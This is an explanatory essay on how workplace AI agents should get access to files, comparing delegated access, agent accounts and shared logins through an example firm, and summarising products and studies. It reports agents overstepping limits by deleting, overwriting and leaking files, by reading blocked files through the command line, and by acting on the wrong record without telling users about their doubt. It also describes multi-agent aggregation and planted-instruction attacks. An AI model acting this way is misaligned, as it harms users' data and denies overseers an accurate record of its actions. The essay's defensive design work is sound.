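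Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues for giving agents their own accounts, using the company's Slack assistant, Claude Tag, as its example. Agents now schedule their own work and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. They also work in channels where, for example, three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, and no one person's permissions would be right every time. The argument about people logging off is weaker than it looks, because a refresh token can let an agent keep using a person's access overnight. The argument about groups is stronger, because if the agent uses the rights of whoever spoke last, what it can do changes from message to message, and a colleague who repeats a question may get a different answer.

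Agent accounts have weaknesses too. Kalyanasundaram notes that service accounts, which organisations have long created for software rather than people, have no designated owner, no expiry date and no link to a responsible person. One industry report that Kalyanasundaram cites counts about 144 non-human identities, including service accounts and access keys, for every human one, and finds that the overwhelming majority have more privilege than they need. An organisation that creates an account for every agent adds to this problem unless somebody reviews what each account can open. South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will receive its output. The two-file account nearly meets this standard, and would fully meet it if Chloe couldn't use the agent.

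### Everyone on Ana's connection

Now suppose Ana builds the agent herself, connects it to Drive with her own login and shares it with the other three. The procedure is the same as for delegated access, except that the token is always Ana's, so the file store checks Ana's rights no matter who asks.

| Person | Files they can open themselves | Files they gain through the agent | Files they can open but the agent can't |
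|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | none | none |
| Ben | 5 | 4 (files 5 to 8) | code notes |
| Chloe | 6 | 3 (files 3, 4 and 7) | sick-leave record |
| Dev | 4 | 5 (files 4 to 8) | code notes |

That makes 12 gains, compared with one for the two-file agent account. Dev, the outside contractor, gains the most files, including the board minutes, the salary table and the redundancy plan. The agent also can't help Ben or Dev with the code notes.

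The access that Ana's connection gives also changes with her job. If she gets access to the sick-leave record for an audit, the agent's other users can reach it too. The agent can also gain users without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the help article for agents that staff build in ChatGPT and share with colleagues, explains that an owner can share an agent with a whole group, and that new members of the group can then use it automatically. A new engineer could therefore ask the agent about the board minutes on their first morning, although nobody has changed the minutes' access-control list.

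The file store records the agent's activity under Ana's name. If Ben asks the agent about the board minutes, the log shows that Ana read them, which looks routine because she is the finance director and reads them often. If the connection also allows changes, Ben could edit the budget as Ana. By default, OpenAI's agents ask for approval before they change anything in a connected app, but the builder can switch this off. Scheduled work runs for as long as Ana's login stays valid. If she leaves and the firm closes her account, the agent loses its access for everyone.

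People choose this arrangement because it's easy. Ana already has a login, and she doesn't have to ask an administrator for a new account or persuade three colleagues to connect theirs. It may do little harm for files that all the agent's users are allowed to read, but the connection usually gives the agent access to other files too.

Using a junior colleague's login doesn't solve the problem. Dev can open the fewest files, but an agent on his connection would still give Ana the code notes and Chloe both the code notes and the technical specification. The same problem affects Anthropic's suggestion that administrators limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member has, because the firm's access rights don't simply widen with seniority.

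### What OpenAI, Notion and Anthropic have chosen

For each app that a workspace agent uses, the builder can choose between an "end-user account" and an "agent-owned account", according to OpenAI's help article, as updated in October 2026. With an end-user account, each person connects their own login, which is delegated access. The term "agent-owned account" is slightly misleading, because the account need not belong to the agent. The builder can connect either a service account created for the purpose, which OpenAI recommends, or a personal login. An agent that uses a personal login is in the same position as the agent on Ana's connection.

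In ChatGPT, the agent can use either option, but in Slack all its app connections must be shared. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of 29 April, explains that Slack can't pause a run while each user logs in. So a builder must switch any end-user connections to shared ones before adding an existing agent to Slack. If Ben could previously use the agent to search only his own five files, in Slack he can use it to search whatever the shared account can open.

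OpenAI warns that people who can use such an agent may be able to reach data through the builder's account. It lets administrators decide which staff may publish agents with shared connections. A builder can also limit what the agent asks an app to do, for example by allowing it to read only one particular Google document. That would make Ana's connection much safer. But these limits apply to requests and don't filter the results. In OpenAI's example, an agent may not search email for the word "confidential", but a permitted search can still return an email containing that word.

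Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, gives its Custom Agents permissions independent of any user's. Notion's *Custom Agents security features*, an undated help page, warns that anyone who can use an agent might get information through it that they couldn't access directly. When someone shares an agent that can read private pages, email or other sensitive material, Notion lists the material and asks for confirmation. People judged data-sharing requests poorly in the experiment by Wu, Yang and colleagues, so this step will probably prevent only some mistakes.

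The agent's entry in the share menu seems more useful. Notion lists an agent there, as it would a person, on every page the agent can open, and anyone with full access to the page can remove it. The entry doesn't distinguish between the agent's tasks, but the salary table's owner can see that an agent can read it.

Notion also requires that at least one of the agent's editors has access to each resource connected to it, and the agent stops if every editor loses access to one of them. As written, this rule allows the agent to combine several people's rights. If Ana and Chloe were both editors, they could together connect files 1 to 8 and the sick-leave record. The agent could then read nine files, more than either editor can open alone. Anyone allowed to use an agent can also view its settings, including which pages it can access. This helps colleagues notice a mistake, but a title such as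 "Redundancy plan" may itself reveal something sensitive.

Whose access Claude uses in Slack depends on the type of conversation, according to Anthropic's documentation of 1 December 2026, when Claude Tag was still in public beta. In channels and group messages, Claude works through service accounts that an administrator has set up, so everyone in a channel gets the same access. In a one-to-one message, Claude uses the person's own account and connections. A separate network service attaches the channel's credentials to outgoing requests, so the model never holds them. A planted instruction therefore can't make Claude reveal the credentials, although it might still make Claude misuse the access they give.

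Anthropic openly accepts that a channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the administrator has given the channel access. It calls this "unusual" but considers it a necessary step for agents that work with teams. Anthropic says that teams get the most from Claude when they grant generous access from the start, but it also recommends starting with a baseline in a few channels and extending it one deliberate grant at a time. The second approach is easier to reconcile with least privilege.

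According to a July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, Claude doesn't respond in channels that include a Slack guest unless an administrator allows it, and never responds in channels shared with another company. If the firm had added Dev as a guest, Claude would not respond in the channel he shares with Ana, Ben and Chloe without an administrator's permission. With an ordinary staff account, he would have the same access through Claude as everyone else there. By default, anyone in the Slack workspace can use Claude, even without a Claude account.

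Claude Tag has since moved some way towards delegated access. In July 2026, Anthropic said that personal connectors, the connections people add to their own accounts, never applied in channels. By September, Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* described them as available there to a limited number of organisations. According to Anthropic's documentation of 2 December, they are on for every organisation on the Team plan, and organisations have no setting to turn them off in channels. Claude first asks the connector's owner for permission, in a prompt only they can see. It then works with their access rights and records its actions under their name. It doesn't use the connector for other people's requests, even in the same thread.

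This weakens one of the arguments for agent accounts in Anthropic's June article, that a shared channel can never become a "side door" into someone's private documents because it involves no personal credentials. Ana can now ask Claude in the shared channel to consult the redundancy plan through her own connection, though she has to allow it and can choose to review the answer before it appears.

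The change also makes it less clear that Slack itself forces products to use shared connections. Slack may be unable to pause a run for a login, but Claude Tag's users connect their tools in advance and only have to approve their use in the channel. Other products could presumably do the same. The difficulty remains for work that nobody has just requested, such as scheduled tasks. Anthropic runs Claude Tag's scheduled tasks, called routines, with the channel's access rather than that of the person who created them.

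### Recording the agent and the person separately

Suppose a competitor learns the price in the client contract, and the firm checks the log to see who opened the file. If Ben's agent worked inside his own session, the log records Ben's name but not whether he or the agent opened the contract. If the agent used its own account, the log records the agent's name, and four people use that agent. If it ran on Ana's connection, the log records Ana's name, even if she was on holiday at the time.

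South argues that agents should stop impersonating users and instead use a token that carries two identities. One field, `sub`, names the person who delegated the authority, and another, `act`, names the agent using it. Ben's request would carry `sub: ben` and `act: status-agent`. The file store can then record that status-agent opened the contract on Ben's behalf. It can also apply different rules to the two, for example by letting Ben open the contract himself but blocking an agent that acts for him.

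Separate identities matter even more when agents pass work to each other. Ben's agent might ask a translation agent to translate the technical specification. If Ben's agent passed on its own token, the translation agent could open all five of Ben's files. In token exchange, Ben's agent instead asks the authorisation server, which issues the tokens, for a narrower one that covers only the specification. Kalyanasundaram recommends doing this at each step of such a chain and keeping both the person and the agent visible to every service involved. Each exchange requires another call to the server, which South notes adds delay.

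Better records also make it easier to watch staff, because the detail that lets the firm trace a leak also lets it reconstruct much of what Ben looked up and when. South acknowledges a deep tension between accountability and privacy. Cryptographic methods can let an agent prove that it is authorised without revealing its identity, but South considers them hard to fit into existing standards. One simpler precaution is to limit who may read the logs.

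A token with one `sub` also works poorly for a group. If Ben asks a question in a channel and Chloe adds a condition, the agent is arguably acting for both. In October 2025, South found no popular protocol for agents that serve several people with different permissions. For now, investigators may have to combine several records. Anthropic says the changes Claude proposes on GitHub, a service for storing code, link back to the Slack thread they came from, so a reader can find out who asked. OpenAI gives larger customers logs of each run and each call to a connected app, which a firm could compare with the file store's log.

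### Matching the arrangement to the work

The comparison below assumes that an agent on a shared connection uses its builder's personal login. If the builder connects a service account instead, the entries for an agent account apply.

| | Delegated access | Agent account | Shared connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rights checked at each file request** | Those of the person asking | The agent's | The builder's |
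| **Name in the file store's log** | The person's, ideally with the agent's | The agent's | The builder's |
| **When nobody is present to log in** | Runs on a stored permission, or waits | Runs | Runs while the builder's login is valid |
| **How it fails** | The agent can open everything the person can | Users reach files they can't open themselves | The same, and the log names the wrong person |
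| **Files gained in the firm** | 0 | 1 with two files, 17 with all ten | 12 on Ana's login |
| **Best suited to** | Questions from one person in private | Recurring or team work on a few files | Trials with files that all users may read |

Delegated access is the safest default for questions one person asks in private, because a mistake in setting up the agent can't give that person access to files they couldn't already open. It doesn't protect against existing oversharing or stop an answer from reaching other people in a channel. For the monthly status report, an account with access to two files is better because the report can run on schedule without depending on Ana's login. A personal login shared with colleagues saves time on the first day but has few other advantages.

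The firm could also check both the agent's rights and the asker's, so that the agent can open only

$$R_p = G \cap A_p$$

Suppose the agent's account covers the project plan, the technical specification and the client contract, and each request is also checked against the asker's own rights. Ana and Ben could use the agent to reach all three files, Dev the first two, and Chloe only the plan. Nobody could use it to reach a file they couldn't already open, and even Ana couldn't use it to reach the salary table, because the agent's account doesn't cover it. In June 2026, Anthropic said it planned to add such a check to Claude Tag for organisations with complex clearance rules, but its documentation of 1 December still describes a channel's own access as the same for everyone who asks. When the status report starts automatically on Monday morning, nobody has made a request, so the firm has to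 decide in advance whose rights to compare with the agent's. The person who set up the schedule may be able to read more than the people who receive the report.

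## Showing the agent some files and withholding others

Ana's status report needs only files 2 and 3, so software has to block the agent from the other eight. The block can come from the file store, a folder that holds only the permitted files, a sandbox around the agent's commands, a filter on its searches, or a policy on labelled files.

| Where the check happens | What it stops | What it misses |
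|---|---|---|
| File store | Any request for a file outside the account's rights | Copies outside the store, and forbidden parts of a permitted file |
| Filtered folder | Opening or listing files that aren't in the folder | Files the agent can reach through other tools |
| Sandbox | Commands that reach outside a set area | Misuse of files inside that area |
| Retrieval filter | Forbidden passages entering the context through search | Files the agent opens without searching |
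| Sensitivity label | The assistant using labelled text that the user may read | Unlabelled files |

The file store is the strongest place for the check because every request for an original passes through it. If the agent's account isn't on the salary table's access-control list, the store refuses the request whether it comes from a search, a script or a planted instruction. But the store controls access only to its own copy. Once a program has built a search index from all ten files, or synchronised them to a laptop, an agent can read the text without going through the store.

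### A folder that holds only the permitted files

One simple way to withhold files is to run the agent in an environment that doesn't contain them. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies in which language models play the staff and hand work to assistant agents. Each assistant runs in a temporary container, a sealed-off environment on a computer, and sees two folders. One is a writable copy of the home folder of the person it works for. The other is a read-only company folder, which the software fills according to ownership, roles, sharing rules and confidentiality. Managers don't automatically get their staff's files. The software never attaches colleagues' private folders to the container, so the assistant has no path by which to request them.

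To revise a shared forecast, an assistant has to copy it and change the copy. Before saving the assistant's changes to the person's permanent folder, the software checks that the changes leave protected locations alone, that the files are valid, and that the changes are based on the current version of the folder. It also records which files the assistant created, changed, moved or deleted, without relying on the assistant's own report. Colleagues can't see the result until the person accepts it and chooses who should receive it, and the software then checks the version, the classification and the recipients' permissions. If a save fails halfway, the system can restore the earlier files, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

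In the firm, Ana's assistant would see all eight of her files in the company folder. For narrower tasks, such as the status report, OfficeTown can give the agent only selected inputs, a working folder and a folder for submitting the result. The experiments by Wei and colleagues measure how well agents do professional work, not how often information crosses these boundaries, so OfficeTown is useful as a detailed design but not as evidence of how well that design protects confidential information.

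### Sandboxes and changes a person can undo

An agent that runs on someone's own computer can usually open whatever that person can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents overwrote files in 44% of those 207 cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. The reports show how the usual protections fail, but not how often agents cause harm, because people tend to report dramatic failures.

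Many agents have a built-in tool for reading files. A rule can stop that tool from opening a particular file, but the agent can still read the file through the command line, and 77 reports involved this kind of loophole. Filters on the text of commands have a similar weakness, because an agent that can't use the standard delete command can delete the file with a line of Python. A sandbox closes both gaps by limiting which files a command can reach, however the command is written. But sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as running a project's tests. Many products then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these prompts some users switch the sandbox off. Even a working sandbox doesn't stop the agent from deleting the files inside it, or from leaking them unless something also limits outgoing traffic.

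Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which moves the control into the filesystem, the part of the operating system that handles every read and write. The name comes from "YOLO mode", a setting in which an agent acts without asking. YoloFS stages the agent's changes, meaning it holds them in a separate area. It keeps a map that links each file's location to a staged version, to the original, or to nothing if the agent has deleted the file. The agent sees the files as if its changes had been made, but the originals stay unchanged. At the end, the user reviews a list of the changes, and only the user can accept or discard them.

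YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If a command does something unexpected, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.

Nobody can undo a read, so YoloFS must control reading in advance. The user can set a folder or file to "allow", "read-only", "write-ask", "ask" or "deny", and anything without its own rule inherits the rule of the folder above it. When a program tries to access a file marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the file and the operation. The user can answer for that operation only or save the answer as a rule. If Ana kept her eight files on a laptop, she could set the salary table to "deny", the technical specification to "read-only" and the project plan to "allow". No command could then open the salary table, and any change to the plan would wait for her review.

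The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 11 small projects. In each, a routine command, such as one that formats code, also deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight projects. In the other three, it treated the changes as a normal part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original. But the changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the eleventh.

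Claude Code completed 99% of 112 routine file operations with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced the average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. OpenAI's Codex completed every task without YoloFS, also with an average of 0.4 interruptions.

The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made an unexpected deletion easy to spot. In a separate speed test, YoloFS needed 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 changed files, but a person could hardly review that many. The test program also approved every permission request, so the study doesn't show whether people would refuse the right ones. YoloFS covers only local files, so a change the agent makes through Google Drive's online interface takes effect immediately.

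### Filtering a search before or after it runs

Office agents often reach files through a search index that covers many people's documents. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out that search engines rank passages by relevance, which has nothing to do with permission. In their tests on an index shared by several groups, 98–100% of probes without a permission check returned another group's data. A secure search for user $u$ with query $q$ should return only

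$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \ \text{ and } \ P(u,d) = \text{permit}\}$$

where $D$ is the whole collection, $\theta$ is the minimum relevance, and $P$ is the access policy.

A system can check permissions during the search or afterwards. Suppose Dev asks what will happen to the team after the second delivery. The three best passages are in the redundancy plan, the next two are in the board minutes, and the sixth is in the project plan, the only one of these files that Dev may read. If the system fetches the best five passages and then removes the forbidden ones, Dev gets nothing. If it searches only the files Dev may read, it returns the passage from the project plan first.

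Arceo and Narsing warn that late filtering loses more useful results as the collection grows. The loss depends on how many forbidden passages rank above the permitted ones. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of agents' saved notes, late filtering lost no useful results, because the system fetched 20 items and only eight distracting ones could take up those places. Checking rights before ranking also lost no useful results, and it kept forbidden items out of all 200,000 contexts tested. Without any check, forbidden items entered 82% of contexts.

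Estimates of the danger of late filtering vary widely because they measure different things. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Namboothiri in which systems that filtered late exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of basic queries. That figure presumably counts all forbidden text that reached the filter, even though a working filter would remove it before the model read it. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated bugs in an application's filter and found leaks in two of 1,000 queries. It found none when the database itself restricted the rows.

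Filtering results after a query can reveal hidden data even if the filter makes no mistakes. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, studied databases that run a query over everything and then remove what the user may not see. The hidden data still affected how long the database took to respond or how it scored the visible results. By sending many carefully chosen queries, the researchers recovered whole hidden records from one widely used database and approximate text from two search systems. A count of leaked results, such as the one in *Beyond Similarity Search*, would not include this kind of leak. Dev would find this attack harder through an agent that writes its own queries than with direct access to the database.

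Early filtering also has drawbacks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a system that stores access information with each passage has to update every affected passage when the policy changes. When Dev leaves, the system would have to update every passage from four files, unless the index stores the names of groups instead of people. The firm could keep separate indexes instead, but its ten files have seven different sets of permitted readers, so it would need seven indexes, or one for each person with 23 file copies in total. The book's example uses a separate index for the most restricted material, an early filter for the rest, and a late filter as a backup. The firm could reasonably do the same, with the sick-leave record in its own index.

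The filter should also follow fixed rules. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* (2026) uses a policy written by an accountable person and checks the asker's role and relationship to the document. It doesn't read the request, so the wording can't affect whether a file is released. *ARBITER* (2025) adds AI checks to ordinary role-based rules and was 85% accurate on synthetic data. At that accuracy, such checks may help as a second layer but shouldn't replace the rules.

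### Labels, and the Copilot fault of early 2026

A sensitivity label is a mark, such as "Confidential", on a document or email. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can set a policy that stops Copilot from using anything with that label. Chloe could then open the sick-leave record herself, but couldn't have Copilot summarise it. The label stays with the file, so it also gives some protection against oversharing if someone moves the record into the project folder.

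In early 2026, this policy failed for some emails. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Copilot Chat could draw on labelled messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. On 3 February, Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324, describing Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages" and blaming a "code issue". The press didn't notice the problem for two weeks. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the fault, but was still monitoring the rollout on 19 February.

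Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls had remained intact, but accepted that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. The statement is consistent with the fault, since the emails were in the users' own folders. However, the policy is meant to keep certain text from the assistant even when the user may read it. Suppose Chloe had sent Ana a labelled email about a colleague's illness, then asked Copilot to summarise her week for the shared channel. The summary could have mentioned the illness, even though Copilot had read only Chloe's own email.

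Even when the policy works correctly, it can reveal that a message exists. Office365ITPros tested it after the fix with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the contents. This does little harm if only the sender sees the reply, but in a shared channel everyone would learn that the project exists.

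### Access to part of a file

Suppose the salary table has columns for name, start date and pay, and the firm wants the agent to answer questions about start dates. Hiding the pay column won't keep the figures from the agent, because it changes only what the screen shows, and a program that reads the file still gets them. The same is true of hidden rows and sheets, and of text under a black box drawn in a PDF. Comments and tracked changes can contain text that the author has removed from the document. The file store may also keep earlier versions, so an agent with access to the version history could read deleted passages.

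The safest solution is to create a new file that contains only the names and start dates, with no formulas that refer to the original and no earlier versions. Somebody then has to update both files whenever a person joins.

A database can restrict access more precisely. *Making Databases Searchable with Deep Context* (2026) describes Tursio, a search product that lets a company set up several connections to the same data. Each connection can cover different tables and columns, and an administrator can add a filter that limits the rows.

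*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) divides the decision into three checks. The system checks whether the user may access the person or thing named in the question, whether the user may access that area of the business, and which fields it should mask. These checks should happen outside the model, before the query runs and before the agent asks the user to choose between possible matches. If Dev asks for "the plan" and the agent replies, "Do you mean the project plan or the redundancy plan?", Dev learns that a redundancy plan exists even though the agent has opened neither file.

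The system should also check permission before it displays file names or snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result. A snippet such as "…the two engineering posts will close in March" already reveals part of the file's content.

A question may also cover both permitted and forbidden material. If Ben asks for the contract price and the names of anyone who may lose their job, the agent can give the price and say that it has no source for the names. It should use the same words whether or not a redundancy plan exists, because a refusal used only when there is a plan would reveal that there is one.

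### When the agent can't see the second match

Withholding files can also lead an agent to change the wrong one. Suppose the status-report account is also allowed to archive files, and Chloe writes, "Archive the plan, we've finished with it." She means the redundancy plan, but the agent can see only the project plan, so it archives that one.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents for this kind of mistake in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, using 16 tasks such as cancelling a flight reservation for a named passenger. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening records and one irreversible action. In some runs, two records fitted the request equally well, and the researchers varied what the search revealed about the second one. An agent that went ahead without asking risked acting on the wrong record. The table shows how often the agents acted.

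| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were careful whenever the search result contained a hint of a second record, but without a hint they acted almost as often as when only one record existed. Zhao and colleagues prove that better reasoning can't solve this. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record exists or two, the agent must act equally often in both cases until it asks the user.

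The researchers then changed a standard test of customer-service agents by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person asking. The original search tool returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in 23% of conversations. Even the two newest models tested did so in about one in five.

Showing the agent both customers' details reduced the errors to 5%, but the agent revealed the other customer's details in 39% of conversations. The researchers also tried hiding the house number. In runs where the user knew their own street, changes to the wrong account fell below 1%. However, when asking which address was right, the agent read out the other customer's street in 64% of the conversations where it could have done so.

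The best version asked for the user's street and compared it with the records on the server, so the agent saw an account only if the street matched. It produced no wrong changes or leaks, and agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. However, the simulated users always told the truth, and anyone who knows a customer's street could pass the check, so a real service would also need to verify who is asking.

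In these tests, the search tool left out records because it returned only one result, not because of access rights. When access rights are the reason, hinting at a second match can reveal a secret. The firm could avoid this by comparing Chloe's request with the titles of all the files she may read, including those outside the agent's grant. The system would find two plans and ask which one she means, and Chloe would learn nothing new because she can open both. If Dev made the same request, the system would find only the project plan.

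Making actions reversible allows damage to be undone, but it doesn't make the agent more honest. When Zhao and colleagues added a way to undo the action, cautious agents acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. In YoloFS, the filesystem produces the list of changes, so the list doesn't depend on what the agent mentions.

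### Working out withheld figures from permitted ones

An agent can also reveal a withheld fact by combining facts that it may share. Suppose the project plan says that the firm pays its four people 400,000 a year in total. Ben knows that he earns 90,000. The handbook still contains the advertisement for Chloe's job, at 80,000, and the client contract gives Dev's annual fee as 100,000. Ben may read all three files, and the agent can answer his question about Ana's pay without opening the salary table:

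$$400{,}000 - (90{,}000 + 80{,}000 + 100{,}000) = 130{,}000$$

Ben could have done this himself, but an agent can find the figures and combine them in response to one question. Rounding the total to the nearest 50,000 would help somewhat, because Ana's pay could then be anywhere from 105,000 to 155,000. The firm also has to be careful about sharing successive totals, since the difference between the payroll before and after someone joins is that person's salary.

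Sensitive information can still be pieced together when each agent has only part of the data. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested 119 scenarios in which several agents each held one table that was harmless on its own, such as a list of customer numbers and names or a list of purchases. An attacking agent questioned them in turn and tried to combine their answers into something sensitive, such as a named person's possible heart condition. In matching scenarios, an agent had to combine answers for a legitimate purpose.

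When the defending agents considered only their own data, they stopped the attacker in 31% of sensitive scenarios with the model Qwen3-32B, 34% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% with GPT-5. The researchers then told the agents which combinations were sensitive, showed them the earlier questions, and asked them to work out what the questioner was trying to learn. This raised the figures to 89–97%, but the share of harmless tasks that succeeded fell from 64–69% to 53–62%.

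The best balance came from letting the agents share their question-and-answer histories and vote on each request, with a single objection enough to block it. This stopped 86–90% of the attacks, while 66–70% of the harmless tasks succeeded, slightly more than with no special defence. The researchers had given the attacker a correct plan for each scenario, so the tests come close to a worst case. But the defending agents knew in advance which combinations to protect.

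An organisation rarely has such a list, and a shared history of everyone's questions is itself sensitive. The firm can fix the obvious cases by hand, for example by removing the payroll total from the project plan or the old job advertisement from the handbook. But it can't list every combination of ten files that might reveal something, and a company with thousands has even less chance.

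## Answering people who have different access rights

An agent that opens only files the asker may read can still reveal their contents to other people, because everyone in a shared channel sees its answer. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent works with the officer's access rights, which cover salary data, but some members of the channel aren't allowed to see salaries. If a question involves pay, the agent can pass every access check, retrieve the figures and post them to the whole channel.

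Kolhe (2026), who works at the identity-software company Okta, traces this to OAuth in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*. Kolhe points out that OAuth's designers had in mind applications that return data to the person who authorised them. In OAuth's specifications, "audience" means the service that receives a token, not the people who read the result.

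### Using only what everyone may read

*Position*, a 2025 paper by Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, argues that a system should check the access rights of everyone involved before it gives the model any content. An assistant drafting an email may use only files that the sender and all the recipients, including anyone copied in, can open. When it helps with a shared document, it may use only files that all of the document's readers can open. The rule is partly meant to stop outsiders from extracting data with instructions hidden in emails, but it also prevents accidents like the one South describes.

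If $V$ is the audience and $A_p$ is the set of files that person $p$ may open, the agent may use

$$R_V = \bigcap_{p \in V} A_p$$

This is the intersection rule. The table compares the rule with an agent that uses Ana's rights whoever else is in the channel.

| Audience | Files everyone may read | Files open with Ana's rights | Of those, closed to at least one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 (files 1 to 8) | 8 | 0 |
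| Ana, Ben | 4 (files 1 to 4) | 8 | 4 |
| Ana, Ben, Dev | 3 (files 1 to 3) | 8 | 5 |
| Ana, Ben, Dev, Chloe | 2 (files 1 and 2) | 8 | 6 |

The result depends on both who is present and how many people there are. Ana and Chloe have five files in common, including the redundancy plan, while Chloe and Dev have only the handbook and the project plan in common.

Suppose Ana asks, in a channel with Ben and Dev, what remains to be built before the second delivery and what the client will pay for it. The agent's software gets the list of members from the chat service and matches each member to an account in the file store. It limits the search to files that all three accounts can open: the handbook, the project plan and the technical specification. If the agent has a grant of its own, the software also removes anything outside that grant. The search finds the passages about unfinished features in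 the specification, and the software adds them to the agent's context. The price is in the client contract, which Dev can't open, so the agent answers the first half of the question and says it has no source for the price.

Ana may want Dev to know the price. Bhatt and colleagues allow for this if a person checks the message before it goes out. The system can then ask for explicit consent to use the restricted material. If the agent sends messages by itself, it has to leave the material out. To know when to ask, the system would need to run a second search across all of Ana's files and keep the results out of the context until she agreed. It should also ask her privately, so Dev doesn't learn that the file exists.

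The person who consents should have the right to share the file as well as to read it. In the researchers' example, the material comes from the user's own mailbox, so the user is the obvious person to ask for consent. But in a firm, Ana may be allowed to read the redundancy plan but not to share it.

The consent also needs clear limits. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, which applies a similar rule to agents' saved notes, limits each exception to one item and one exact set of people. Exceptions can't be combined, so if Ana let the agent discuss the contract with her and Dev, and separately with her and Chloe, it couldn't use the contract in a channel with all three. This may be stricter than Ana intended, but it prevents the system from inferring a permission that nobody gave.

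### What the guarantee depends on

Bhatt and colleagues say their design "provably protects confidentiality". Their argument is that if every reader could have opened every file in the context, an answer drawn from those files can't disclose a file that is closed to one of them. This is true however the model behaves, whereas a filter on finished answers will sometimes miss a leak.

The argument depends on the access-control lists being correct. If someone mistakenly moves the salary table into the shared project folder, the intersection rule lets the agent quote it to all four people. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that lists can be wrong and change over time, and say organisations must detect and correct the errors. The rule also doesn't stop the agent from working out a withheld figure from permitted files, as in the example of Ana's pay.

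The system also has to identify the readers correctly. Dev might use a private email address in the chat service and a company account in the file store. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* relies on a component that matches such accounts to one person, and the paper's guarantee fails if the match is wrong. If the component matched Dev's account to Ben, the agent could discuss the client contract with Dev while still following the rule.

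In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) handles uncertain membership by assuming that anyone might be reading, so the agent can use only public material. The firm hasn't marked any files as public, so an unidentified account in the channel would leave the agent with no files to use. Liu tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios about agents' memories. No forbidden fact entered the context, and the system fell back to public material in all 16 cases that required it. As Liu notes, the absence of leaks follows from the rule's design, so the test mainly shows that the software applied the rule correctly. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, however, every policy that withheld material when an identity was uncertain also withheld some material that readers were entitled to see.

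The software has to repeat the check for each reply. Suppose Ana and Ben are discussing the contract with the agent and then add Dev to the conversation. A search on Dev's first question would cover only the three files they all share, but the context may still contain passages from the contract. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* therefore checks the complete context before every call to the model, including retries. To apply the same check to file passages, the agent would need to remove the contract passages from the context or start a new context.

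A file that everyone in a conversation is allowed to read can still be out of place there. Ana and Chloe can both open the salary table, but they might not want the agent to bring up a colleague's pay while they are rewriting the handbook. The intersection rule can't be used to decide whether a file is appropriate to the conversation.

### Large channels, guests and people who join later

Under the intersection rule, adding a reader never gives the agent more files and often leaves it with fewer. In a channel of 50 people chosen at random from a large company, a file that 95% of staff may open has about an 8% chance of being usable, since $0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$. Real channels aren't random, and engineers in the same channel will share access to more files than this. But in a company-wide channel, the agent can use only the files that every employee may read. Bhatt and colleagues describe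 the same trade-off for models trained on company files, where making a model available to everyone can mean excluding much of the material that makes it useful.

A channel's audience can also be larger than its member list. According to Anthropic, any Slack user can search public channels by keyword, so people who never joined a channel can find an answer posted there. It is safest to assume that everyone in the organisation can read a public channel.

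Glean, which sells workplace search, bases all its public replies in Slack only on material that anyone in the organisation can open, according to its *Understand Public Mode responses*. The replies also leave out live content from connected apps, because fetching it depends on one user's access, so they may miss recent changes.

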